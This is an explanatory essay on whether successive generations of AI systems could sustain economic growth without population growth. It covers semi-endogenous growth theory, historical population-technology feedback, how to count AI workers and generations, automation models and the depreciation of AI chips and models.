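# Can successive generations of AI drive economic growth without population growth?

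## Why economic growth has depended on population

According to a leading theory of economic growth, living standards can keep rising at a steady rate only if the population keeps growing, because people find new ideas and each new idea is harder to find than the last. AI systems may come to do that work, with each system helping to build a better one. Could growth then continue at the same pace without population growth?

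Economic growth is a rise in output, the total value of the goods and services that a country or the world produces in a year. Economists mostly follow output per person because it comes closest to measuring how well people live. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, doubling roughly every 35 years. Semi-endogenous growth theory, which the Stanford economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, ties growth to population more closely than the other theories that try to explain it. "Endogenous" means that progress comes from research within the model rather than from outside it. "Semi" means that the long-run pace still depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

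### Output, capital and ideas

A production function is a formula for how much an economy can make from what it has. A common version is

Y = K^α (A L)^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much capital matters.

Suppose α is one third. Doubling the machines, with the same workers and technology, then raises output by only 26%, and doubling output takes eight times the machines. Economists call this diminishing returns. Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that workers eventually have as many machines as they can handle, so one more adds very little. Machines also wear out. The cost of replacing them rises in proportion to their number while output rises more slowly, so eventually all savings go into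 replacements and saving alone can no longer produce growth.

Adding workers along with the machines only partly solves the problem. If a second factory is identical to the first and employs as many people, output doubles, but so does the number of people who share it, which leaves nobody richer.

A second factory needs its own building, machines and staff, but it can use the same blueprint as the first. Economists call ideas "nonrival" because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) uses the example of a spreadsheet. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the program only once. Income per person therefore depends on capital *per person* and the *total* stock of ideas. A larger population has more inventors, and their ideas raise everyone's income, not just their own.

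In the long run, capital grows at the same rate as output. The formula then implies that output grows at the growth rate of A plus the growth rate of L, and that output per person grows at the growth rate of A alone. The American record is consistent with this. The ratio of capital to output has barely changed since the 1950s, and Jones attributes none of the growth in income per person to changes in that ratio.

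### The law of idea production

What makes A grow is research. Jones's law, in the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the change in technology per unit of time. L now counts researchers only, and δ is their basic productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 68% faster rather than 100% faster. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, each further 1% improvement takes more research than the last. At β = 0, the law reduces to the older "fully endogenous" theory, in which a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth forever.

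To find the long-run growth rate, divide both sides by A. The growth rate of technology, g, is then δ L^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. With a research workforce growing at rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at βg. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn / β

The long-run growth rate, λn/β, does not depend on how productive researchers are or how many there are. A society that moves more of its people into research grows faster for a while and ends up permanently richer than it would have been, but its growth rate gradually returns to λn/β. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in a fuller model with capital and research spending. In that model, saving more or spending more on research changes the level of output, while long-run growth depends on population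 growth.

The usual estimates come from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who in 2020 compared research effort with the progress it produced. In their figures, as reported in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), research effort across the whole US economy grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, and β is 2.4 if λ is assumed to be 0.75. β varies a great deal between technologies. Keeping the density of computer chips growing at 35% a year took 18 times as much research at the end of the period as in the early 1970s, but chips improved so much in that time that their β is only about 0.2. For corn and soybeans, β is 6 or 7.

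With the economy-wide values, the formula gives technology growth of 0.75 × 4.3 / 2.4, or about 1.3% a year. At that rate, technology doubles in roughly 52 years, during which the research workforce has to grow ninefold.

Now let the workforce stop growing. With L fixed, the law makes the quantity A^β rise by the same amount every year, and the growth rate after t years is

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β g₀ t)

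where g₀ is the rate at the start. From 1.3%, growth falls to about 1.0% after ten years, 0.5% after 50 and 0.3% after 100. It never reaches zero, and technology never hits a ceiling. But over that century technology improves by about 80%, where a growing workforce would have nearly quadrupled it.

The data cannot easily separate λ from β, but these results do not depend much on their exact values. With λ = 1, the same history implies a β of 3.1, which leaves the long-run rate almost unchanged at 1.4% and makes the slowdown somewhat quicker, to 0.4% after 50 years. Whether knowledge goes out of date matters more. Jones's law assumes that it does not, but in the model of Le Van and colleagues part of it does each year, so with a constant population the balanced path has no growth. They also find that if existing knowledge hampers new discovery strongly enough, the economy may not settle down,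 and innovation can rise and fall in cycles. However, they present the parameter values behind the more complex cycles as a stress test of the theory, not an estimate.

Some researchers doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) reviews the dispute. Klüppel and Knott (2023) estimated an exponent on existing knowledge of between 1.02 and 1.24, which in the notation here puts β slightly below zero. They agree that research has become less productive, but suspect the cause is how firms and universities organise it. If they are right, a constant workforce could keep growth going indefinitely. However, research effort rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 without technological progress speeding up, and poor organisation would have to explain most of that.

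### Researchers and population

The research workforce has grown by 4.3% a year, far faster than the population, mainly because the share of people doing research has risen. That share cannot keep rising forever.

This matters for how one reads the theory. Jones splits the 2% annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s into its sources:

- 0.7 percentage points from the rising share of people in research
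- 0.5 from longer schooling
- 0.3 from a better allocation of workers and other resources, including less discrimination against women and Black Americans
- 0.2 from more people in paid work
- 0.3 from population growth

Population growth accounts for under a fifth of income growth over the last 75 years. (The split between research share and population is rough, since Jones assumes the ratio λ/β is one third rather than estimating it here.) The claim that growth depends on population therefore applies to the very long run and describes this period poorly. It rests on the fact that the other sources of growth on the list all have limits. Time in school can't exceed a lifetime, and the share of people doing research can't exceed 100%. Once those sources run out, population growth of 1% a year would support income growth of only 0.3% a year.

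The share of people who work as researchers may be able to keep rising for a long time. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people do research now. If their number kept growing by 4.3% a year while world population stayed constant, it would take about a century for one person in ten to be a researcher. Jones thinks there is ample room for such growth, especially in China and India and among women. But across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, growth in research employment slowed from 4.1% a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.8% a year between 2003 and 2018.

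Better human researchers probably can't substitute for more researchers for long. An extra year of education makes a person perhaps 5% more productive, so a researcher with twenty years of education is much more productive than someone with none. But the next cohort, with the same twenty years, is no better than the last. For education to produce lasting growth, the amount people learn per hour at school would have to rise in full proportion to what their parents knew, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that it does.

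### When more ideas meant more people

For most of history, more people produced more ideas, and those ideas in turn allowed the population to grow. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) models this feedback and tests the model on population estimates going back a million years.

The model assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so technology grows faster when there are more people. It also assumes that the land can feed only a limited number of people at a given level of technology. When somebody invents a better way to farm, incomes rise for a while, more children survive, and the population grows until income per person is back where it was. The larger population then finds more ideas. Kremer therefore predicts that the population's growth rate will be proportional to its size.

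The estimates fit it surprisingly well. In 10,000 BC there were about 4 million people, and their number grew by 0.0045% a year, a rate at which doubling takes about 15,000 years. In AD 1 there were 170 million, growing by 0.06% a year. By 1750 there were 720 million, growing by 0.4%, and in 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2%. Across the whole series, annual growth is about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

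The figures for early times are guesses based on archaeology. But the slope is nearly the same when Kremer uses only the period after 200 BC, for which there are Roman and Chinese censuses.

A rival explanation is that technology grew faster over time because each invention made the next one easier, and that population growth followed. Kremer replies that, to match the historical record, every doubling of technology would have to make technology grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up by anything close to that much.

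Among societies that had no contact with each other, those with more land, and so more people to begin with, saw faster technological progress. The smallest societies could even regress. Tasmania lost technology over thousands of years, and the people of nearby Flinders Island died out. This comparison seems to be better evidence that larger populations cause faster progress than a worldwide trend, which can have many causes, but it rests on very few cases.

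The loop broke because rising income changed how many children people had. At low incomes, extra money helps more children survive, but at high incomes parents' time is worth more, education costs more, and families get smaller. Once technology improved too fast for population to keep up, income per person rose, eventually past the point where birth rates fall. Davidson dates the break to about 1880. Annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. After that, growth in the richest economies stopped accelerating. More output no longer led to more people. Davidson covers this history because more output could one day lead to more AI systems.

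### If the population shrinks

A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to hold steady. In 2015–2020 the fertility rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones asks what the theory implies if world population eventually falls rather than levelling off.

The answer is much worse than a slowdown. If the research workforce shrinks at a steady rate η (eta), new ideas dwindle so quickly that all the progress still to come adds up to a finite amount. Technology approaches a ceiling:

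A* = A₀ (1 + β g₀ / (λη))^(1/β)

where A₀ is today's level. With the numbers of the earlier example and a workforce that shrinks by 1% a year, the ceiling is twice today's technology, and half of the remaining gain arrives within about 64 years. Jones starts from slower growth, at 1%, and gets a final income 60% to 90% above today's. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet: living standards stand still while humanity slowly vanishes.

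A shrinking population ends growth even if ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0). Income then levels off at a higher level than if ideas did get harder to find, about 2.7 times today's income in Jones's example. So even those who reject that premise have reason to worry about a shrinking population, unless something other than people does the research.

A shrinking population would leave each person with more machines only if it fell faster than machines wear out. Jones puts the likely fall in population at 1% a year or less, and the wear on capital at 3% to 5% or more. The assumption that population will fall is less secure. Groups with large families make up a growing share of any population in which everyone else has few children, and Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, which has had more than seven births per woman in recent decades. Jones accepts that this could matter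 but leaves it out of the model.

### Exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

These histories involve different kinds of growth. Growth is *exponential* when the percentage rate stays the same, as with American incomes since 1870. It is *super-exponential* when the percentage rate keeps rising, as with world population until the 1960s. Ord uses *singular* only for growth that would reach infinity at a finite date. The table shows four quantities that all start at 1 and initially grow at 3% a year, compounded continuously.

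| Growth rate | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls, as with a constant research workforce (β = 2.4) | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| Stays at 3% (exponential) | 1.35 | 1.82 | 2.46 | 3.32 |
| Rises by 0.1 points each year (super-exponential) | 1.42 | 2.23 | 3.86 | 7.39 |
| Rises in proportion to size (singular) | 1.43 | 2.50 | 10.0 | infinite since year 33 |

After ten years the last two rows are almost impossible to tell apart. Ord stresses that a rising growth rate makes growth singular, meaning infinite in finite time, only if the rate rises quickly enough as the quantity grows. A rate proportional to any positive power of the quantity is enough, but a rate proportional to its *logarithm* produces growth that is extraordinarily fast without being singular.

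The table also shows when growth becomes "explosive", Davidson's term for world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times today's pace. Growth reaches 30% in year 30 in the singular row, but would take 270 years to get there in the row above.

In Kremer's equation, the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so population becomes infinite at a finite date. In 1960, three electrical engineers, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes that they were joking. That date has passed, and the world has about eight billion people. Ord treats an infinity in a model as a sign that something the model leaves out must become dominant before that date. For population, that factor was the falling birth rate, which became dominant within a decade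 or so of the engineers' paper.

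## What counts as an AI generation and as an unchanged population

In Jones's law, L is a number of people, and people are easy to count. If AI systems do the research, L has to measure AI labour instead. Ord uses the formula

L = C A

where C is compute, the stock of hardware on which AI systems run, and A now stands for the efficiency of their software, meaning how much work they do with each unit of compute. The product is often called effective compute. It can grow while the number of people stays the same, and even while the number of chips stays the same. Whether that is growth "without population growth" depends on which population one has in mind.

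### More chips, more copies or a better system

Imagine a data centre that runs 10,000 copies of an AI system, each of which does as much work as one human researcher on the tasks it can do. The owner could build a second, identical data centre and run another 10,000 copies. Or the developer could release a successor that does the same work with half the compute. The first data centre could then run 20,000 copies, which would double the AI workforce without adding people or chips.

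A successor might instead cost as much to run as the old system but do things the old one could not. For example, it might design experiments as well as write the code for them. The data centre would still run 10,000 copies, but each would be more useful than before.

| Change | Compute | AI workforce | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 data centre | 10,000 | original |
| A second data centre | 2 data centres | 20,000 | original |
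| A successor that needs half the compute | 1 data centre | 20,000 | original |
| A successor that does new tasks at the old running cost | 1 data centre | 10,000 | wider |

Actual successors can combine these changes. If a new system does more tasks but needs twice the compute per copy, the workforce halves from 10,000 copies to 5,000. If each copy works twice as fast on the same compute, 10,000 copies do the work of 20,000, so the size of the workforce has to mean how much work the copies can do, not how many are running.

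*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes efficiency improvements from capability improvements. An efficiency improvement lets a new system do the old tasks about as well with less compute or data. A capability improvement lets it do new tasks, or do old ones better. Reducing the compute needed for *inference*, which means running a finished model, lets a developer run more copies. Reducing the compute needed for *training* lets the developer build a more capable model with the same chips, but does not by itself increase the number of copies.

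Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts better work on an old task as an efficiency gain, on the grounds that quality and cost are interchangeable within a single task. If a successor writes better code at the same running cost, Chan and colleagues would therefore call it a capability improvement, while Tadepalli would treat it as an increase in the workforce.

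"The same hardware" is also slightly imprecise. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) that OpenAI uses about 44% of its compute to run models. The rest goes to training and experiments. If OpenAI used all of it to run models, it could run about 2.3 times as many copies without new chips or better software. But it could do this only once, and it would have no compute left to train a successor. Tadepalli avoids this problem by counting only the compute that runs automated researchers.

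### Counting AI workers

In the example, each copy does the work of one researcher. For real systems, the conversion is very uncertain.

Epoch AI starts from tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and estimates that OpenAI's systems produced about 19 trillion of them a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. A second method uses the tokens needed to complete a task. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. By that measure, the output equals the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI combines the two methods to estimate 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides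 the available compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain, gives only about 100,000.

A year later, Chan and colleagues used the token method to estimate that a single company could replace between 2 million and 200 million top researchers, if AI systems as good as those researchers cost no more to run than today's systems.

A count that is ten times too high every year still has the right growth rate, which is what Jones's formula for long-run growth uses. But the conversion from tokens to workers can change from one system to the next. If a successor uses four times as many tokens on each task, at the same cost per token, the workforce falls to a quarter even though the number of tokens a day stays the same.

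None of these figures measure which jobs AI can do. Epoch AI warns that OpenAI could not replace 7 million employees, because there are many tasks its systems cannot do, however much compute they use.

### Instances, lineages and generations

Treating AI systems as a population requires defining an individual. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), which models how humans and AI affect each other's numbers, defines an *AI instance* as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference AI model. An AI model that needs five times as much compute counts as five instances.

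Their AI population therefore measures the amount of hardware. When the successor in the data centre needs half the compute, 20,000 copies run but the population stays at 10,000. This makes sense for a theory about AI systems that compete for hardware, but it means better software alone does not increase the population.

A *lineage* is a group of AI instances that share an inherited policy, or way of behaving, such as a model family like GPT together with its successors. The developer's design determines how faithfully a trait passes from one AI generation to the next, as biology does in animals. The instances of a lineage may also share hardware and model weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves), so one fault can affect all of them.

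It is not always clear whether such instances are many individuals or one. In September 2026, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Lo and Zhao mostly assume that each instance acts independently. They consider this assumption most natural for separate copies, and only an approximation when several instances make up one large model. An appendix covers the opposite extreme, in which the whole lineage acts as one.

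An *AI generation* is one cycle in which a developer trains a system, deploys it and replaces it. Lo and Zhao put the length of a cycle at three months to a year. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, so it contains between 25 AI generations (one a year for 25 years) and 120 (four a year for 30 years).

That range matters because efficiency gains compound. If each AI generation were 3% more efficient than the last, efficiency would double over 25 generations but rise 35-fold over 120. Lo and Zhao note that the definition of a generation also affects one of their results, an upper limit on how much helpful behaviour natural selection can sustain.

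Four generations a year may be hard to sustain, since Chan and colleagues report that a training run alone can take three months or more. A developer can get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, but then it is unclear whether each improved version counts as a new generation.

Ord raises a similar problem with *generation time*, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI. Ord warns that some loops in AI development have no clear, separate generations. The term "generation time" comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. For a human population, it is the average age of parents when their children are born.

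Several loops can also run at once, at different speeds. An AI system might take seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. It takes months to develop a better method for the main training run, and decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. A twenty-year loop would span 20 to 80 of the cycles that Lo and Zhao describe.

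So replacing one AI system with another is different from AI contributing to AI progress. If human researchers did all the work, there would still be AI generations, but no feedback loop. Economic growth depends on the time from one system to the successor it helps to build, and Ord shows that growth can reach a singularity only if that time shrinks towards zero. The survival of cooperative behaviour depends on how often a new system replaces an old one, whoever built it.

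### Three readings of "without population growth"

The question of whether AI can sustain growth without population growth can mean three things:

- With growing hardware, the number of people is constant while machines multiply.
- With fixed hardware, the numbers of people and machines are both constant, but better software lets the same machines do more work.
- With a fixed workforce, the numbers of people, machines and effective AI workers are all constant, and only the range of tasks that AI can do grows.

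The view that AI can replace population growth if companies keep building data centres does not necessarily conflict with the view that it cannot do so when the workforce is fixed.

Growth in hardware fits ordinary growth theory most closely, because machines are capital. The economists Trammell and Korinek distinguish automating production, which lets machines make more machines, from automating research, which lets them make better ones. Machines that make more machines play the role of births in a human population, and they can multiply much faster. As Epoch AI points out, nobody can double the human population in a year, but OpenAI's spending on compute rose from $6 billion to $13 billion between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

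Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also look beyond software. In their model, progress in one field of research speeds up others, and higher output pays for more research. Lo and Zhao's model also belongs here, since their AI population can grow only if compute does. But their human population grows or shrinks depending on how AI systems behave.

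Research on a "software intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, usually assumes that hardware is fixed. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks whether AI could improve dramatically within months on a fixed stock of compute. In *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI describes a feedback loop in which better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on its existing chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Chan and colleagues also assume fixed hardware in their main calculation.

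The reason for holding hardware fixed is that a developer can put better software to work almost immediately, whereas new chips need factories and data centres that take years to build. This assumption is reasonable for an acceleration that lasts months, but much less so for one that lasts a human generation, over which the stock of chips would surely change. Tadepalli also holds the number of human *researchers* fixed, which is stricter than the question requires, because a country with a constant population could still move more of its people into research.

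A fixed workforce is the strictest case, because nothing that resembles a population grows. Tadepalli treats it as a special case of the fixed-hardware model, one where AI systems become more capable but no more efficient. Efficiency gains act like population growth for AI labour. Suppose the data centre's 10,000 copies can do 50 equally large research tasks, with 200 copies on each. If a successor can do 80 such tasks, the same number of copies leaves 125 for each task.

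One could deny that this case is distinct by counting a better worker as several workers. Chan and colleagues count this way when they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability. A system twice as capable then counts as two workers, so the workforce is no longer fixed. They call the assumption "potentially questionable" and add that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

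Tadepalli illustrates the objection with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If research depends only on the total number of effective workers, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason to keep the number of AI workers separate from what they can do. Ord similarly argues that models in which A measures efficiency describe a "labour explosion" rather than an explosion of intelligence.

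## Growth from machines that replace human labour

If the stock of hardware can grow, the most direct way to grow the economy with a constant population is to have machines do workers' jobs. This does not require AI to do any research. Output can keep growing even if human research slows down, as long as machines help make more machines.

### Machines that can do every job

In the simplest case, a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, then write output as the sum of what machines and workers produce:

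Y = aK + bL

Here a is output per unit of capital and b is output per worker. Suppose people save and invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction d of the capital wears out or goes out of use each year. Capital then changes by sY − dK a year. Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

g = sa + sbL/K − d

With L constant, the middle term shrinks towards zero as machines accumulate, which leaves

g = sa − d

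Output and output per person eventually grow at this rate too. Output per unit of capital never falls below a, so diminishing returns do not stop growth. It can continue without more people or new ideas.

This growth need not be fast. If capital is worth three years of output, then a, the annual output per unit of capital, is 1/3. If people also save 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth is 25% × 1/3 − 5%, or about 3.3% a year, close to what the world economy manages today. Explosive growth of 30% a year, at the same rates of saving and wear, would need an a of 1.4, meaning that machines would have to produce 1.4 times their own value every year.

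If a rises, growth speeds up. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double in number in the first year and triple in the second. In the example, if a rose by 2% a year, growth would go from 3.3% to 11.7% after 35 years and 28% after 70. This growth is faster than exponential, but output would not become infinite in finite time. However, a rises only if something improves it, and a constant number of human researchers would improve it ever more slowly.

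Automation may also raise the saving rate, because owners of capital save more of their income than wage earners do. But it could instead lower the rate. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which low wages leave young people with little to save, and the capital stock shrinks. Trammell and Korinek find that if *a* keeps rising at a steady rate, saving is unlikely to fall fast enough to prevent super-exponential growth. For saving to fall that fast, people would have to become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they got richer.

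Firms can start using robots even if robots never get cheaper, because wages rise as capital accumulates, and a robot with a fixed price eventually costs less than the worker it replaces. If α, the exponent on capital in the ordinary production function, is one third, this happens once the robot costs less than twice the capital per worker. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, which is about $424,000 per worker. A machine that could do everything an average worker does would therefore pay for itself at any price below about $850,000, provided it lasted as long as other equipment.

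### Machines that can only partly replace workers

Most machines still need people to some degree. Economists measure how much with the *elasticity of substitution*, ε (epsilon): when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital, firms raise the ratio of capital to labour they use by ε%. The corresponding production function is

Y = [c(aK)^ρ + (1 − c)(bL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

where c is a weight between 0 and 1.

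If ε is below 1, ρ is negative, so the capital term vanishes as K grows and output approaches a ceiling that depends on the number of workers. If ε is above 1, the labour term becomes negligible and output ends up proportional to capital. Growth without more workers therefore does not require perfect substitution, where ε is infinite.

The table shows what happens when capital increases a hundredfold while technology and the number of workers stay the same. Output starts at 1, and labour's share of income starts at two thirds.

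| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labour's share of income | Wage, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 99.5% | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 4.6 | 67% | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 16 | 17% | 4 times |
| Infinite | 34 | 2% | unchanged |

When the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 2, labour's share of income falls sharply, but wages quadruple because total income grows so much. Wages stagnate only when machines are perfect substitutes for labour.

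An elasticity above 1 does not guarantee lasting growth, because the machines must also be productive enough when they work almost alone. With an elasticity of 2, output per unit of capital in this example falls towards a ninth of its starting level. If it started at 1/3, an economy that saved 25% of output would eventually be unable to offset 5% depreciation.

Trammell and Korinek say the elasticity is currently no higher than 1. They also see no sign yet of the changes that should come before a growth explosion, such as faster growth or a steep rise in capital's share of income.

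They compare the effect on wages to that of immigration. If robots had the same mix of skills as the existing workforce, wages would return to their old level once there was enough capital for everyone to work with. If the robots' skills were different, human workers as a group would gain, though people in the jobs that robots do best could lose.

But wages can also fall. Trammell and Korinek imagine an economy where some goods need only robots and others need both workers and equipment. When robots improve, investors build more of them and less equipment for workers. If α is one third, wages rise only if technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots.

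Land and other natural resources could slow growth too, since nobody can build more of them. They receive less than 5% of income today. If their share were a constant 5%, long-run growth would be 20 times the growth rate of technology, compared with 1.5 times when machines cannot replace workers. But growth would stop without technological progress, so with fixed resources the economy again depends on research in the very long run. Trammell and Korinek still think a hard limit is far away. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth.

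People could also keep their share of income if machines built other machines without help but consumer goods still needed human labour. If the elasticity for consumer goods were 1 and α were one third, consumption would grow a third as fast as capital, so capital growth of 20% a year would raise consumption by 6.7% a year. This result depends on the elasticity being exactly 1. If it is lower, human labour again limits consumption.

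### Hanson's early model

The economist Robin Hanson worked out much of this in the 1990s. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), he wrote that machines able to substitute for people could make growth ten times faster, while wages fell as fast as computer prices. The full version of the paper is *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*.

Output in this model depends on technology, labour, ordinary computers and other capital. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first these machines cost too much, so nobody builds any. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build as many of these machines as will pay for themselves, and the wage must match the cost of a machine.

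Hanson assumes that human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Labour initially receives 25% of output and ordinary computers 2%, and the exponent on other capital is 0.5. Before machine intelligence, growth is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

where 34.7% is the continuous rate at which computer prices fall. After machines take over labour's role, it is

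(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

The economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Population growth adds about 0.8 percentage points to growth before the change and nothing afterwards, because it doesn't appear in the second formula.

However, almost all of the 45% comes from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling, the second formula would give only 4.3%. Hanson takes the price decline as given, but chip progress has needed a rapidly growing research workforce. The result therefore does not show that 45% growth could continue with a constant number of human researchers.

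People in this model can get richer even as their wages collapse, if they keep owning a constant share of the capital. Growth is slower if some customers insist on human service. If human-only jobs kept an exponent of 0.05, the economy would double every 27 months.

Hanson ignores physical wear but counts falling prices as a cost of owning computers, since an investor who waits a year can buy the same computer for less. With prices falling by 34.7% a year and an interest rate of 5%, a computer has to earn about 40% of its price every year to be worth buying.

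### What rapid replacement does to capital

In the formula g = sa − d, faster replacement of machines raises d. The table shows the effect when people save 25% of output.

| Output per unit of capital (a) | Depreciation (d) | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 1/3 | 30% | negative |
| 4/3 | 30% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% |

In the second row, a machine-only economy would shrink by about 22% a year. An economy with workers would lose machines until human labour again produced most of its output, and growth would then stop. To get back to 3.3% growth, machines would have to yield four times as much per dollar invested. Rapid turnover helps only when each new generation of machines improves on the last by enough to make up for the loss from scrapping it.

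A machine can lose most of its market value without producing any less. Whelan (2002), in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity*, gives the example of a light bulb that lasts exactly ten years. A buyer would pay less for it each year, but it gives as much light in its ninth year as in its first.

Whelan builds on Robert Solow's 1959 model of *vintage capital*, in which each machine embodies the technology of the year it was built. Suppose new computers improve by 20% a year and old ones physically decay by 5%. An old computer then loses roughly 25% of its value a year, because firms move workers and other equipment to newer models. But the economy's computing capacity decays by only 5% a year. The improvement is already counted as greater capacity in the new machines, so subtracting the full 25% would count it twice.

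So the 30% in the table applies to machines that owners stop using. Whelan explains that owners retire a working computer once it earns less than its support costs. In 1998, American firms spent $2.30 on IT staff and consultants for every dollar they spent on hardware. For AI chips, much of the running cost is electricity and cooling. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) notes that a working chip can become nearly worthless if power and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output.

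### How long AI chips keep their value

Epoch AI found that computing performance per dollar spent on AI chips rose by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, the cost of buying the same performance as an existing chip falls by about a third every year, even if that chip still works perfectly.

Wear is a much smaller problem. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) reports that one computing centre replaced 0.36% of its A100 chips and 0.82% of its newer H100s each year. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, for reasons other than failure.

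Large technology companies spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. The investor Michael Burry thinks this is too long, and estimates that it will understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Another critic, Brightman, puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. By Brightman's figures, an H100 chip earns $36,000 in its second year, a 137% return, but loses $4,400 in its fourth (Fortune, 2026). When electricity is scarce, an old chip also uses power that a newer one could use to do much more computing.

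Rents for some older AI chips have so far risen instead of falling. Digital Citizen reports that H100s rented for just under $2 an hour at the start of 2026 and that the price then climbed towards $3. Before late 2025, most observers had expected H100 rents to drop as the next generation arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The head of Silicon Data, which tracks rental prices, said in November that rents on some older chips were still rising.

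This is good evidence that owners are not scrapping chips after three years, but weaker evidence about how long chips will last once supply catches up. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, points out that Nvidia's next generation could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older chips. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that prices during a shortage or a glut can mislead in either direction. Rajgopal also reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. If so, a new AI generation can make existing chips more valuable.

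AI hardware does not yet seem able to pay for its own expansion. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* cites an analysis by Azeem Azhar, which found that AI computing outside China had $25 billion in revenue and $21 billion in depreciation in the first quarter of 2026. Without outside investment, the industry would need to reinvest 84% of its revenue just to keep its hardware stock constant. The stock grows because investors add money. The comparison is rough, since users may gain more from AI than they pay for it.

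The models that run on these chips lose value much faster than the chips do. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between AI models, in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. A leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. A model's weights do not wear out, so this loss is entirely due to obsolescence. Zhang and colleagues calculate that only a seventh to a quarter of spending on new versions adds to the total value of the stock of models, and the rest offsets depreciation.

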